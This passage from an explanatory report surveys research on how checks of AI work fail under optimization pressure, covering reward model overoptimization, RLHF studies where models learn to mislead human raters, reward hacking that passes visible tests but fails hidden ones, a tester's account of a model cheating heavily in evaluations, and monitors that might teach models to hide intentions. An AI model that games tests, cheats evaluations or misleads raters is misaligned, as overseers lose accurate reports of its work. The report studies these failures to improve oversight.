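AI developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train another model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when that training goes too far. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then searched for answers the smaller ones scored highly. The gold score rose, then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

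When the search consisted of picking the best of *n* answers, this formula fitted the results:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

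Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. But the gold judge was itself an AI model, so the experiment showed that one model's scores can diverge from another's. It didn't measure whether people liked the answers less.

### Persuading human raters

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The tasks were questions about long stories and programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

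Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

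They repeated one of the training runs with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't explain all of the original result.

Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human supervisors often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues tested only one setting, didn't repeat the study with human judges, and accept that training for human approval gives models some incentive to mislead. Their work weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect, and suggests that a lot depends on how much evidence the checker has. A board that judges a 200-page proposal from a two-page summary is in much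 the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers further evidence that a model's answers can win more approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the same kind of test, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead, which is called *paltering*.

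### Three qualities of a check

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba argues that coding agents have made programs easier to write than to check. The team describes a check by three qualities. *Scalability* is whether the check can produce as many verdicts as training needs with few resources. *Faithfulness* is how fully the verdicts reflect what the user wanted. *Robustness* is whether the verdicts stay faithful when inputs are unusual and as the decider gets stronger.

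The team thinks most checks have only two of these qualities. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. AI judges are cheap and cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. The team may be overrating experts, since the human judges in Wen and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers.

The team tried four kinds of reward on its own models:

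| Source of the reward | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Repairing existing programs | Adding a monitor that penalized suspicious shortcuts raised honest successes from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| AI judges with a checklist | Building web pages | A judge that operated the page was a better guide for training than judges that only read the code or looked at screenshots |
| Users' reactions | Everyday programming | Success on one internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1% |
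| An AI agent that inspects the whole program | Writing programs from scratch | Training on examples the agent selected led to a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for as many random examples |

The automated test results show how misleading a visible check can become. The tests passed 68.8% of attempts by the unmonitored model and 61.1% by the monitored one. However, 28.6% of the unmonitored model's attempts passed by shortcuts, compared with only 0.6% of the monitored model's. Someone who compared only the totals would have preferred the unmonitored model, even though it had far fewer honest successes.

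But the same monitor supplied the penalty in training and counted the shortcuts afterwards. The 0.6% leaves out any shortcut that the monitor can't recognize, and training may have made those more common. The team kept updating the monitor as reviewers found new shortcuts, which should reduce the problem. A monitor that played no part in training would give a more trustworthy figure.

The web-page judges also agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. An average can hide this weakness, since the judges still ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91. A check can therefore be good enough to compare deciders but too unreliable to settle a single decision.

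Users are closer to the ground truth, but they rarely say what they think. An AI judge classified 76.6% of their messages after the opening request as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Many satisfied users probably moved on to their next request without commenting.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. Its experiments support this for tests and AI judges, but they don't show that every fixed check eventually fails. Lean's kernel can stay the same however capable the prover becomes, although the statement it checks may not be the one the user wanted proved.

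### Visible and hidden tests

A team can estimate how far a check has drifted from its purpose by keeping a second check hidden. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system. The agents could run a visible set of tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set combined the same features in ways that the written specification already required. The measure is simple:

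gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden results. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length predicted the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21).

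Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. In one run, an agent wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure then chose another version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This version is like the worthless proposal in the funder's pool, and the search found it because it had enough tries.

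Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent scored well without doing what the user wanted. That seems too broad, because deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. Features that worked separately but failed together were much more common. The hidden tests may also be harder, in which case even an engineer's program would show a gap, though the engineer had never run the visible tests.

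Adding visible tests does not reliably reduce the gap. Visible tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but a wider set of tests increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Optimization pressure can also leave an evaluator without a usable measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

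METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same standard set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
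| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is far beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures only whether the model can pass. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

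METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The two lower estimates depend on METR recognizing the cheating. METR warns that a future model that misbehaved much less in tests might have learned to avoid detection. METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained Sol against its written reasoning, because such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. The same worry applies to any monitor used to penalize a model during training, including the Qwen Team's.

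### AI systems that check AI systems

Catalini and colleagues warn that using another AI system to check decisions when people can't keep up creates false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Their argument is theoretical and they don't measure the effect, but a small calculation shows why shared blind spots matter more when the decider can keep trying.

Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and can never solve the other half. A checker passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent tries 100 tasks once each, 50 correct answers and 5 wrong ones pass, so 9% of the passes are wrong. Now suppose the agent can retry rejected tasks, up to 20 attempts per task, and each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing. About 44 of the 50 impossible tasks will pass, and 47% of all passes will be wrong.

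The table shows what happens if a second checker, with the same 10% miss rate, must also approve each answer.

| Second checker | Wrong passes after one attempt | Wrong passes after up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses exactly what the first one misses | 9% | 47% |
| Misses half of what the first one misses | 5% | 39% |
| Misses wrong answers independently of the first | 1% | 15% |

Even an independent second checker can't fully offset the effect of 20 attempts. An agent that learned from each rejection could get wrong answers accepted faster.

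A checker built on the same model as the decider can still be useful if it has to gather evidence. In *VeriHarness* (2026), the model that did the work compares several of its own attempts, using evidence from the working environment to settle disagreements and to question answers on which all the attempts agree. Revising the work with this evidence improved average performance by more than six points over a single attempt, for both models tested. Such evidence should be less prone to shared errors than a second opinion, because a program that crashes will crash whichever model runs it. But the model still chooses what to examine and may overlook the same thing twice.

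The Qwen Team had a similar experience with the AI agent that inspected whole programs. At first the agent often read the code without running it, and it sometimes repaired a program before grading it or excused the program's failures. The team had already told the agent to run tests. After they added instructions to try the whole program, leave the code unchanged and read only what it needed, its rate of picking the best of up to four programs rose from 58% to 67%. Adding more rules lowered the rate to 60%.

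With the better instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70% accuracy as the judge, only slightly better than the 67% for one of Qwen's own models. But these figures don't measure shared errors, which a team could measure with planted faults.

### Rating a check twice

A rater can account for optimization pressure by rating each check twice, once for an *indifferent decider*, which isn't trying to pass the check, and once for a *searching decider*, which sees the check's verdicts and keeps trying to pass. Both ratings need a second check that is closer to the ground truth and whose verdicts the decider never sees.

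Suppose an agent writes one code change for each of 200 tasks without access to the visible tests. It then redoes the tasks from scratch with access to the tests and as many attempts as it will have in real use.

| | Indifferent | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the visible tests | 70% | 98% |
| Pass both the visible tests and the hidden check | 62% | 74% |
| Gap | 8 points | 24 points |
| Share of visible passes that hold up | 89% | 76% |

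The indifferent agent wasn't trying to pass the tests, so its 8-point gap reflects ordinary weaknesses in them. The search added another 16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7. It also produced more good changes, so the team may well want to allow it. But a pass is now weaker evidence that a change is good, and the team should use the 76% when it decides how far to trust the agent's work.

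If a model's developers trained it on similar tests, even its first attempt is already partly optimized to pass them. In that case, code that people wrote without access to the tests would be a better baseline, provided that the tasks are equally hard.

The rater should repeat the second measurement with, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the hidden pass rate levels off while the visible one keeps rising, further attempts add only false passes. If the hidden rate falls, the team should limit the number of attempts. The rater should report the decider and the number of attempts with the rating, and measure again when either changes.

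A hidden check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tests 20 agents and keeps the one with the best hidden score, it is partly selecting for lucky errors in the check. The team can replace some of the hidden cases each time, or have an expert examine a random sample of work that passed everything. A small gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't prove the work is good, since hidden tests can cover only some of the ways people will use a program.

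The method also works for human deciders. A funder could have a second panel, whose preferences the applicants had no chance to study, rescore a random sample of proposals. If the second panel scores the accepted proposals much lower, and the drop is larger than random differences between panels would produce, applicants have probably learned to please the first panel. This still compares one opinion with another. If no hidden check is closer to the ground truth than the visible one, the rater should leave the second rating blank instead of copying the first.

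## Combining the measures into one rating

Measuring a decision in all these ways produces a cost ratio, a delay, a number of decisions, an overlap, a result from a hidden check and perhaps a flag. Someone choosing among fifty decisions will want to combine these into one number. Several published scales do something similar, but most rate how easily an AI system could learn a task, which can be very different from how easily a person could check a decision.

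### Scales for training and scales for checking

Wei lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, and a checker can assess a solution in seconds, check many at once, give verdicts that closely match the solutions' quality, and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. *Verifiability*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives three conditions for an AI system to be able to practise a task: the system can start a new attempt ("resettable"), it can make many attempts ("efficient"), and an automated process can score each one ("rewardable").

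A kidney transplant isn't resettable, because surgeons can't take the kidney back and try another patient. But an auditor can easily check whether the transplant service followed its waiting-time rule. Other tasks are easy to practise but hard to check. Karpathy counts time spent watching videos as verifiable, and a website can measure it and train a system to increase it. But YouTube's experience with "trashy" videos suggests that a quick gain in viewing time is weak evidence that a recommendation was good.

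To delegate work to AI, a company needs a system that does the work cheaply and human checking it can afford. Where AI makes expert work cheap but checking stays expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect companies to have a financial incentive to use AI agents even if they can't afford human oversight. A scale that measures only ease of training can't be used to identify such work.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. It rates decisions directly by *ambiguity*, meaning how much the data leave the answer open, and *risk*, meaning how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo. It recommends automating decisions that are low on both and having people lead those that are high on both. For clear but risky decisions,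 it recommends strict limits and a person who handles exceptions. One NZ, a telecommunications company, set the limit that it could never get a customer's price wrong, and used that limit to decide which customer requests its agents could handle alone.

Ambiguity is the part of this matrix closest to checkability, but it combines two different problems. When trustees decide whether to keep a fund manager, the ambiguity comes from noisy returns, and more data would help. More data would not help with allocating a kidney, which is ambiguous because people disagree about the standard.

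*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates these problems by sorting tasks into three classes. In a *fully verifiable* task, the correct answer follows from the information given. In an *ideally verifiable* task, it would follow if someone supplied the missing context. In an *unverifiable* task, some disagreement would remain even with that context. However, the missing context is sometimes impossible to supply, as it is for a rejected research programme.

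*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) introduces the most detailed of these scales, the RL Feasibility Index. RL stands for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

| Scale | What it rates | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Ease of training | Agreement, speed, scale, noise and ranking | Outcomes of options not taken, and whether the check survives optimization |
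| Karpathy | Ease of training | New attempts, number of attempts and automatic scoring | Whether the score reflects what people want |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Ease of training | Eight dimensions, after excluding physical work | Noise, outcomes of options not taken, and whether the check survives optimization |
| MIT CISR | How people and AI should share a decision | Ambiguity and risk | Cost, delay and noise of the check |
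| *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* | Whether anyone can check an answer | Missing context and disagreement | Cost and delay of the check |

All five measures also leave out the danger of running the check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the most direct feedback is often the least safe. Giving patients a new drug shows whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but much less informative. Similarly, a court could learn which defendants would return by releasing all of them. If a check is too dangerous to run, a rater should treat it as unavailable, however quick and inexpensive it would be.

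### How the RL Feasibility Index works

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate 17,951 work tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, a database of jobs in the US economy. They gave the model the job title with each task because the same words can describe different work. For example, a statistical assistant who has to "prepare reports" can be formatting tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer with the same task can be weighing qualitative evidence.

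The model first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero and the rating stops, which happened to 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores. For the rest, the model names the main output and predicts which of eight dimensions will be the biggest obstacle. It then scores each dimension with a whole number from 1 to 10, and must write its justification before each score. If the predicted obstacle doesn't match the lowest score, that is a sign of inconsistent reasoning. The table summarises the rubric and gives the average scores for tasks judged not to need a physical body.

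| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the work, they disagree, and there is nothing to inspect | A program can check it with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The task needs live markets or real people with something at stake | The setting is already digital and costs almost nothing to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | Critical information is unspoken or physical | All the information is available digitally | 5.8 |
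| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions depend on earlier ones | The task takes one step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and general | Constant, immediate and specific to each step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complicated software that no script can operate | Plain text, code or a direct machine interface | 6.6 |
| Output | Nothing tangible, because the quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product that someone can grade | 6.6 |

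The index is the average of the eight scores, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the important tasks. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, while dishwashers and stonemasons are among the 47 occupations that score zero.

Dishwashers score zero on the index even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean, so the index is far from a measure of checkability. Of the eight dimensions, only verification, feedback and output are mainly about checking, while the others mostly affect practice. For example, a lawyer's varied cases may make her work harder to learn, but variety alone doesn't make any one contract harder to check. Under the rubric, the model must also consider training methods that could plausibly exist within five years, so the index is partly a forecast.

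Even the verification score combines problems that need different remedies. A funder can pay more for rare experts, but paying more won't settle a disagreement about values or produce something to inspect where nothing exists.

Scoring physical tasks as zero also affects comparisons between jobs. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give psychotherapy outcomes as an example of contested judgement, yet mental health counsellors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. That median is only 28.9 because physical tasks lower the scores of many occupations.

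### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The eight dimensions have equal weight. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue that a task with perfect verification and no simulation is no easier to train on than one with perfect simulation and no verification. That is a good reason to weight the two equally, but also a reason not to average them. If each is useless without the other, a high score on one shouldn't make up for a low score on the other.

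They also call simulability a prerequisite and say that training is impractical without it. Yet a task rated 1 for simulability and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, higher than the average for any occupation. Each dimension is one-eighth of the total, so the lowest rating on one can lower a task's score by at most 12.5 points.

Tasks that score high on some dimensions and low on others may be rare. Scores on the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and one common factor accounts for 69% of their variation. The main exception is tool access, which is almost unrelated to the others, so it can raise the overall score of a task that nobody can verify. However, the same model gave all eight scores in one response, so its general assessment of a task may have influenced each of them.

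The table compares three ways of combining eight scores into one result on the index's scale from 0 to 100. Under the product rule, the rater converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the eight numbers, takes the eighth root and multiplies by 100.

| Rule | Seven 9s and a 1 | Seven 9s and a 2 | Eight 7s | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77.8 | 79.2 | 66.7 | Strengths can make up for any weakness |
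| Product | 0 | 68.5 | 66.7 | Strengths can make up for any weakness except a zero |
| Minimum | 0 | 11.1 | 66.7 | Strengths never make up for a weakness |

If the score of 1 is for verification, the mean ranks a task that nobody can reliably check above one that is fairly good in every respect. Using the minimum reverses the order.

The product is very sensitive at the bottom of the scale. Raising the lowest score from 1 to 2 raises the result from 0 to 68.5, which is higher than the result for the task with eight 7s. Few raters could defend choosing a 2 over a 1 well enough to justify such a large change. Multiplying makes more sense when the scores are probabilities. Suppose a check works only if the question is clear (90% likely), the evidence arrives (80%) and the reviewer reads it correctly (90%). If these are independent, the check works about 65% of the time.

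When every score is either pass or fail, the product and the minimum are the same. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes a grading method of this kind for AI agents' written work, in which failing one criterion reduces the whole score to zero. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it would pass only 35% of the time. An agent learns little when it passes so rarely, so the method also records which criterion it failed.

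*Good Benchmarks* (2026) likewise requires every test problem for AI to meet all of its criteria. One is that a program can check the answer and will almost certainly catch errors and accept correct solutions, which rules out requests such as making a game more fun. This strictness suits people who write test problems because they can replace bad ones, but a transplant service still has to make its hardest decisions.

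The minimum also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on one score, which may be wrong. If a task deserves a 7 on all eight dimensions and each rating has a typical error of one point, the lowest of the eight ratings will average about 5.6. Adding more dimensions would lower it further, even if the task deserved a 7 on those too.

A rater can also leave the scores uncombined, as a *profile*. This avoids assuming how strengths and weaknesses trade off, but readers must then judge that themselves, and two managers may rank the same decisions differently. Some trade-offs are reasonable, such as accepting a check that takes more work because it gives an answer sooner. But a quick answer doesn't help if the decider has learned to pass the check.

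### A scorecard for the six decisions

The scorecard below has five scores and a flag for contested correctness. Each score runs from 0 to 4, using these bands:

| Score | Cost ratio | Delay, or time to collect enough decisions | Overlap, or share of passes that hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Under 0.1 | Under 3 months | Over 95% |
| 3 | 0.1 to 1 | 3 months to 1 year | 80% to 95% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 years | 50% to 80% |
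| 1 | 10 to 100 | 5 to 25 years | 10% to 50% |
| 0 | Over 100 | Over 25 years | Under 10% |

The number of decisions needed has to be converted into the time it takes to make them, because the number alone is misleading. Comparing two agents takes 430 code changes, while the trustees need only 32 decisions about a fund manager. But the trustees decide once a year, so they need 32 years instead of nine weeks.

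The other times are also based on 430 decisions. The scorecard assumes that a court releases 1,000 defendants a year, a regulator approves 20 cancer drugs a year, a hospital transplants 100 kidneys a year and a funder starts three programmes a decade. Overlap counts as complete or nearly complete where the result of the other option is visible, as with two versions of a program or two managers' returns. The last score, robustness, is the share of a searching decider's passes that also pass a hidden check.

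All the scores are illustrative. Some follow from earlier examples, but others are guesses, especially those for robustness outside software. The brackets show a plausible range.

| Decision | Cost ratio | Delay | Decisions needed | Overlap | Robustness | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a code change | 3 (2–3) | 4 (2–4) | 4 (3–4) | 4 | 2 (1–3) | No |
| Approving a cancer drug | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–2) | 1 (0–2) | 3 (1–3) | 3 (2–3) | Possibly |
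| Releasing a defendant | 3 (2–3) | 3 | 3 (2–4) | 3 (1–3) | 1 (1–2) | Yes |
| Keeping a fund manager | 4 (3–4) | 3 | 0 (0–1) | 4 (3–4) | 1 (1–2) | No |
| Funding a research programme | 2 (1–3) | 1 (0–1) | 0 | 0 (0–1) | 1 (0–2) | Yes |
| Allocating a donor kidney, by years of life gained | 1 (1–2) | 1 (0–2) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) | Yes |

The ranges partly reflect real differences between decisions of the same type. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats the effort needed for verification as a property of a claim rather than of a whole task. In a logic puzzle, one clue may rule out the claim that the Dane owns the dog, while another wrong answer may take several clues to rule out. Similarly, a code change's score for delay falls from 4 to 2 if the team cares mainly about security holes, and a cancer drug's overlap falls from 3 to 1 if its trial had no comparison group.

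The next table ranks the decisions by the mean and by the minimum of the five scores. If two decisions have the same minimum, the one with the higher second-lowest score ranks above the other.

| Decision | Mean (range) | Rank by mean | Minimum | Rank by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a code change | 3.4 (2.4–3.6) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Releasing a defendant | 2.6 (1.8–3.0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeping a fund manager | 2.4 (2.0–2.8) | 3 | 0 | 5 |
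| Approving a cancer drug | 2.2 (1.0–2.6) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Allocating a donor kidney | 1.6 (0.8–2.6) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Funding a research programme | 0.8 (0.2–1.4) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both rules rank the code change first and the research programme last. They differ most on the fund manager, who is third by the mean and fifth by the minimum. The minimum seems right here, because quick access to her returns doesn't shorten the 32-year wait.

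The middle of the ranking is much less certain than it looks. The ranges for the defendant, the fund manager, the drug and the kidney all overlap, so modest changes in the guesses could put those four in almost any order. Each range assumes that all five scores are at their worst or best together, which is unlikely, but a difference of 0.2 points is still too small to justify delegating one of these decisions before another.

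The mean also counts time twice, since the delay and the number of decisions needed both measure a wait. A rater could average those two before combining them with the rest. The minimum avoids this, but it can stay the same when a decision becomes easier to check. If a court made its check on releases more robust, raising that score from 1 to 3, the minimum would also rise from 1 to 3, but shortening the delay instead would leave it at 1.

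For these reasons, a rater should publish all the scores and list the lowest first, with its cause, for example "0, because returns are noisy". A manager can then see what to fix first, and a reader who disagrees with a score can see how much depends on it.

The scorecard doesn't measure whether the checkers make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns about "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria and which people systematically misjudge. Reviewers with a shared bias can be quick, inexpensive and consistent, so a decision they check could still get a good profile.

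The flag can matter more than the choice of rule. If the authority chooses waiting time as the standard for allocating kidneys, the auditor no longer needs to know any patient's outcome. The five scores, guessed as before, might become 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3. The mean would then double from 1.6 to 3.2, and kidney allocation would move up to second place under both rules, without any new information about patients.

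## Testing the ratings and using them to order delegation

Many of the scores on the scorecard were guesses, and another rater might have guessed differently. Before relying on such ratings, a manager should check whether raters agree and then whether the ratings predict anything.

### Whether raters agree

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's RL Feasibility Index rates how easily AI could learn a task. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the main model and had two others, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, apply the same rubric. For individual tasks, the ratings from each pair of models correlated at between 0.868 and 0.898. For whole occupations, Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings correlated at 0.971 with GPT-5.6 Luna's and 0.965 with GLM-5.3's.

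Much of the models' agreement on tasks is about which ones need a physical body. Each model gives a zero to about 43% or 44% of tasks for this reason, and Gemini's average for the rest is 52. The published averages imply that this split accounts for about 80% of the variation in Gemini's scores. Two models that agreed on every zero would therefore have a correlation of about 0.8 even if their other scores were unrelated. The correlation among non-physical tasks would be a better test of agreement.

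Models agree less when they rate *AI exposure*, a measure of how much AI could speed up a job. A widely used rubric by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rates tasks by whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could halve the time they take without lowering quality. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply this rubric to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Depending on the model, the estimated effect of AI on local labour markets was either significantly negative or positive but insignificant.

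These results don't show that the exposure rubric is worse, because they use different measures of agreement. If one rater always scores higher than another by the same amount, fewer labels match but the correlation is unaffected. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of agreement for the same ratings. Nine AI models rated the exposure of 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Rerunning the same model changed the ranking very little, while switching between versions of Google's model changed it about as much as switching to another company's.

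Averaging ratings from several models makes the scores more stable. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated the content of Chinese job advertisements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single model was 0.92 for manual skill but only 0.57 for how well AI and people complement each other. Averaging the ratings from all fourteen raised reliability to at least 0.95 on every dimension.

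### Why agreement isn't enough

A stable average can still be wrong. Henseke and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

rating = true value + error shared by all raters + the rater's own bias + random error.

Averaging many raters reduces the last two parts but not the shared error. For example, every model may have been trained on text saying that fund managers' returns are public, and so rate the decision to keep a manager as easy to check. Nine models would then all give high scores that don't account for the 32-year wait. Similar models are especially likely to share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

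Asking AI models to rate AI is also somewhat circular. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin and her co-authors' objection that the technology under study is measuring its own reach. A company could reduce this problem by having people rate some of the same decisions, preferably people who have checked such decisions. These raters may also share a mistake, but it is less likely to be the same one the models share.

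Agreement between the dimensions of a rating is also hard to interpret. In the RL Feasibility Index, one common factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.75 between the seven dimensions other than tool access. The model's general impression of a task may have influenced all the scores it gave, but the qualities may also occur together in the tasks themselves, since work on a computer is often easy to simulate, observe and check.

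To find out which, a rater could have a different model score each dimension without seeing the other scores. If the correlations fell sharply, the general impression was probably causing them. The test matters because a general impression can hide the one weakness that makes a decision uncheckable. The fund manager scored 4 for the cost of checking and 0 for the number of decisions needed, and a rater who gave her a 2 for both would have missed the problem.

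### Whether ratings predict anything

If checkable tasks are easier for AI to learn, ratings should predict which tasks AI masters first. Wei offers some support, observing that most benchmarks proposed for AI have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few of them for comparison, so we can't tell from this record how much checkability helped.

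Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how automation could spread when doing a task produces data, the data make AI better at the task, and companies then use AI for more of it. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite the paper for the view that verifiable tasks produce more useful training data. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any rating, but it suggests why a rating might predict only the early order of automation. If data from each task also improve AI at some other tasks, and chains of such links connect the whole economy, the model predicts that AI will eventually do nearly everything, regardless of how much data each task started with.

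Researchers can also compare ratings with what people use AI for. Henseke and colleagues found that their exposure index predicted which British workers reported using AI, with an *AUC* of 0.72. This means that in a random pair of one worker who uses AI and one who doesn't, the user will have the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the index measures exposure rather than checkability. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave comparing their own index with actual adoption to future work.

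Records from AI platforms depend on who uses each platform, so they are not necessarily more objective than surveys. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the data for an analysis. The estimated employment effect changed by a factor of 1.9, and data from one company's consumer and business services gave estimates in opposite directions.

A score can predict an outcome without measuring what it is meant to measure. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared exposure scores with the abilities that 773 occupations require. Two of the best-known scores, the AI Occupational Exposure index and Eloundou and colleagues' measure, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability. Both were associated with higher wages, but the association reversed after Rai controlled for cognitive content. These two scores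 seem to measure mostly how much thinking a job requires. A third score, based on the text of patents, didn't have this problem, though Rai notes that nobody has shown that it measures AI exposure either.

A checkability rating could similarly turn out to measure only whether a task is office work. The RL Feasibility Index has a correlation of 0.854 with human ratings of AI exposure across all tasks, but −0.102 among tasks that don't need a body. The first correlation is high mostly because both measures give low scores to physical work. The second suggests that the index measures something other than exposure, but not that it measures how easily people can find mistakes. None of these studies compares ratings with how often or how quickly people find errors.

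### A study with planted errors

In a direct test, raters would first write down, for each of 40 kinds of decision, what share of errors they expect trained checkers to find in an hour, a day and a week. The research team would then copy 50 old files of each kind and plant one realistic error in each of 20 copies. Checkers would review all 50 copies with their usual tools, without knowing how many contained errors. The team would record how many planted errors the checkers found, how long it took, and how often they objected to a sound file.

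With only 20 errors per kind of decision, the measured detection rates depend partly on luck. Checkers who can find half of all errors could easily find anywhere from 6 to 14 of the 20. Suppose the true detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across kinds of decision and a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings. Luck would lower the observed correlation to about 0.53, and with 40 kinds of decision its 95% interval would run from 0.27 to 0.72. A study of this size could show whether the ratings are useful at all, but it couldn't distinguish good ratings from excellent ones.

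The team should also test whether the ratings predict detection better than a simple question, such as whether people do the work on a computer. Otherwise, a good result might have the same explanation that Rai found for exposure scores.

The greater difficulty is that many of the errors that matter most can't be planted:

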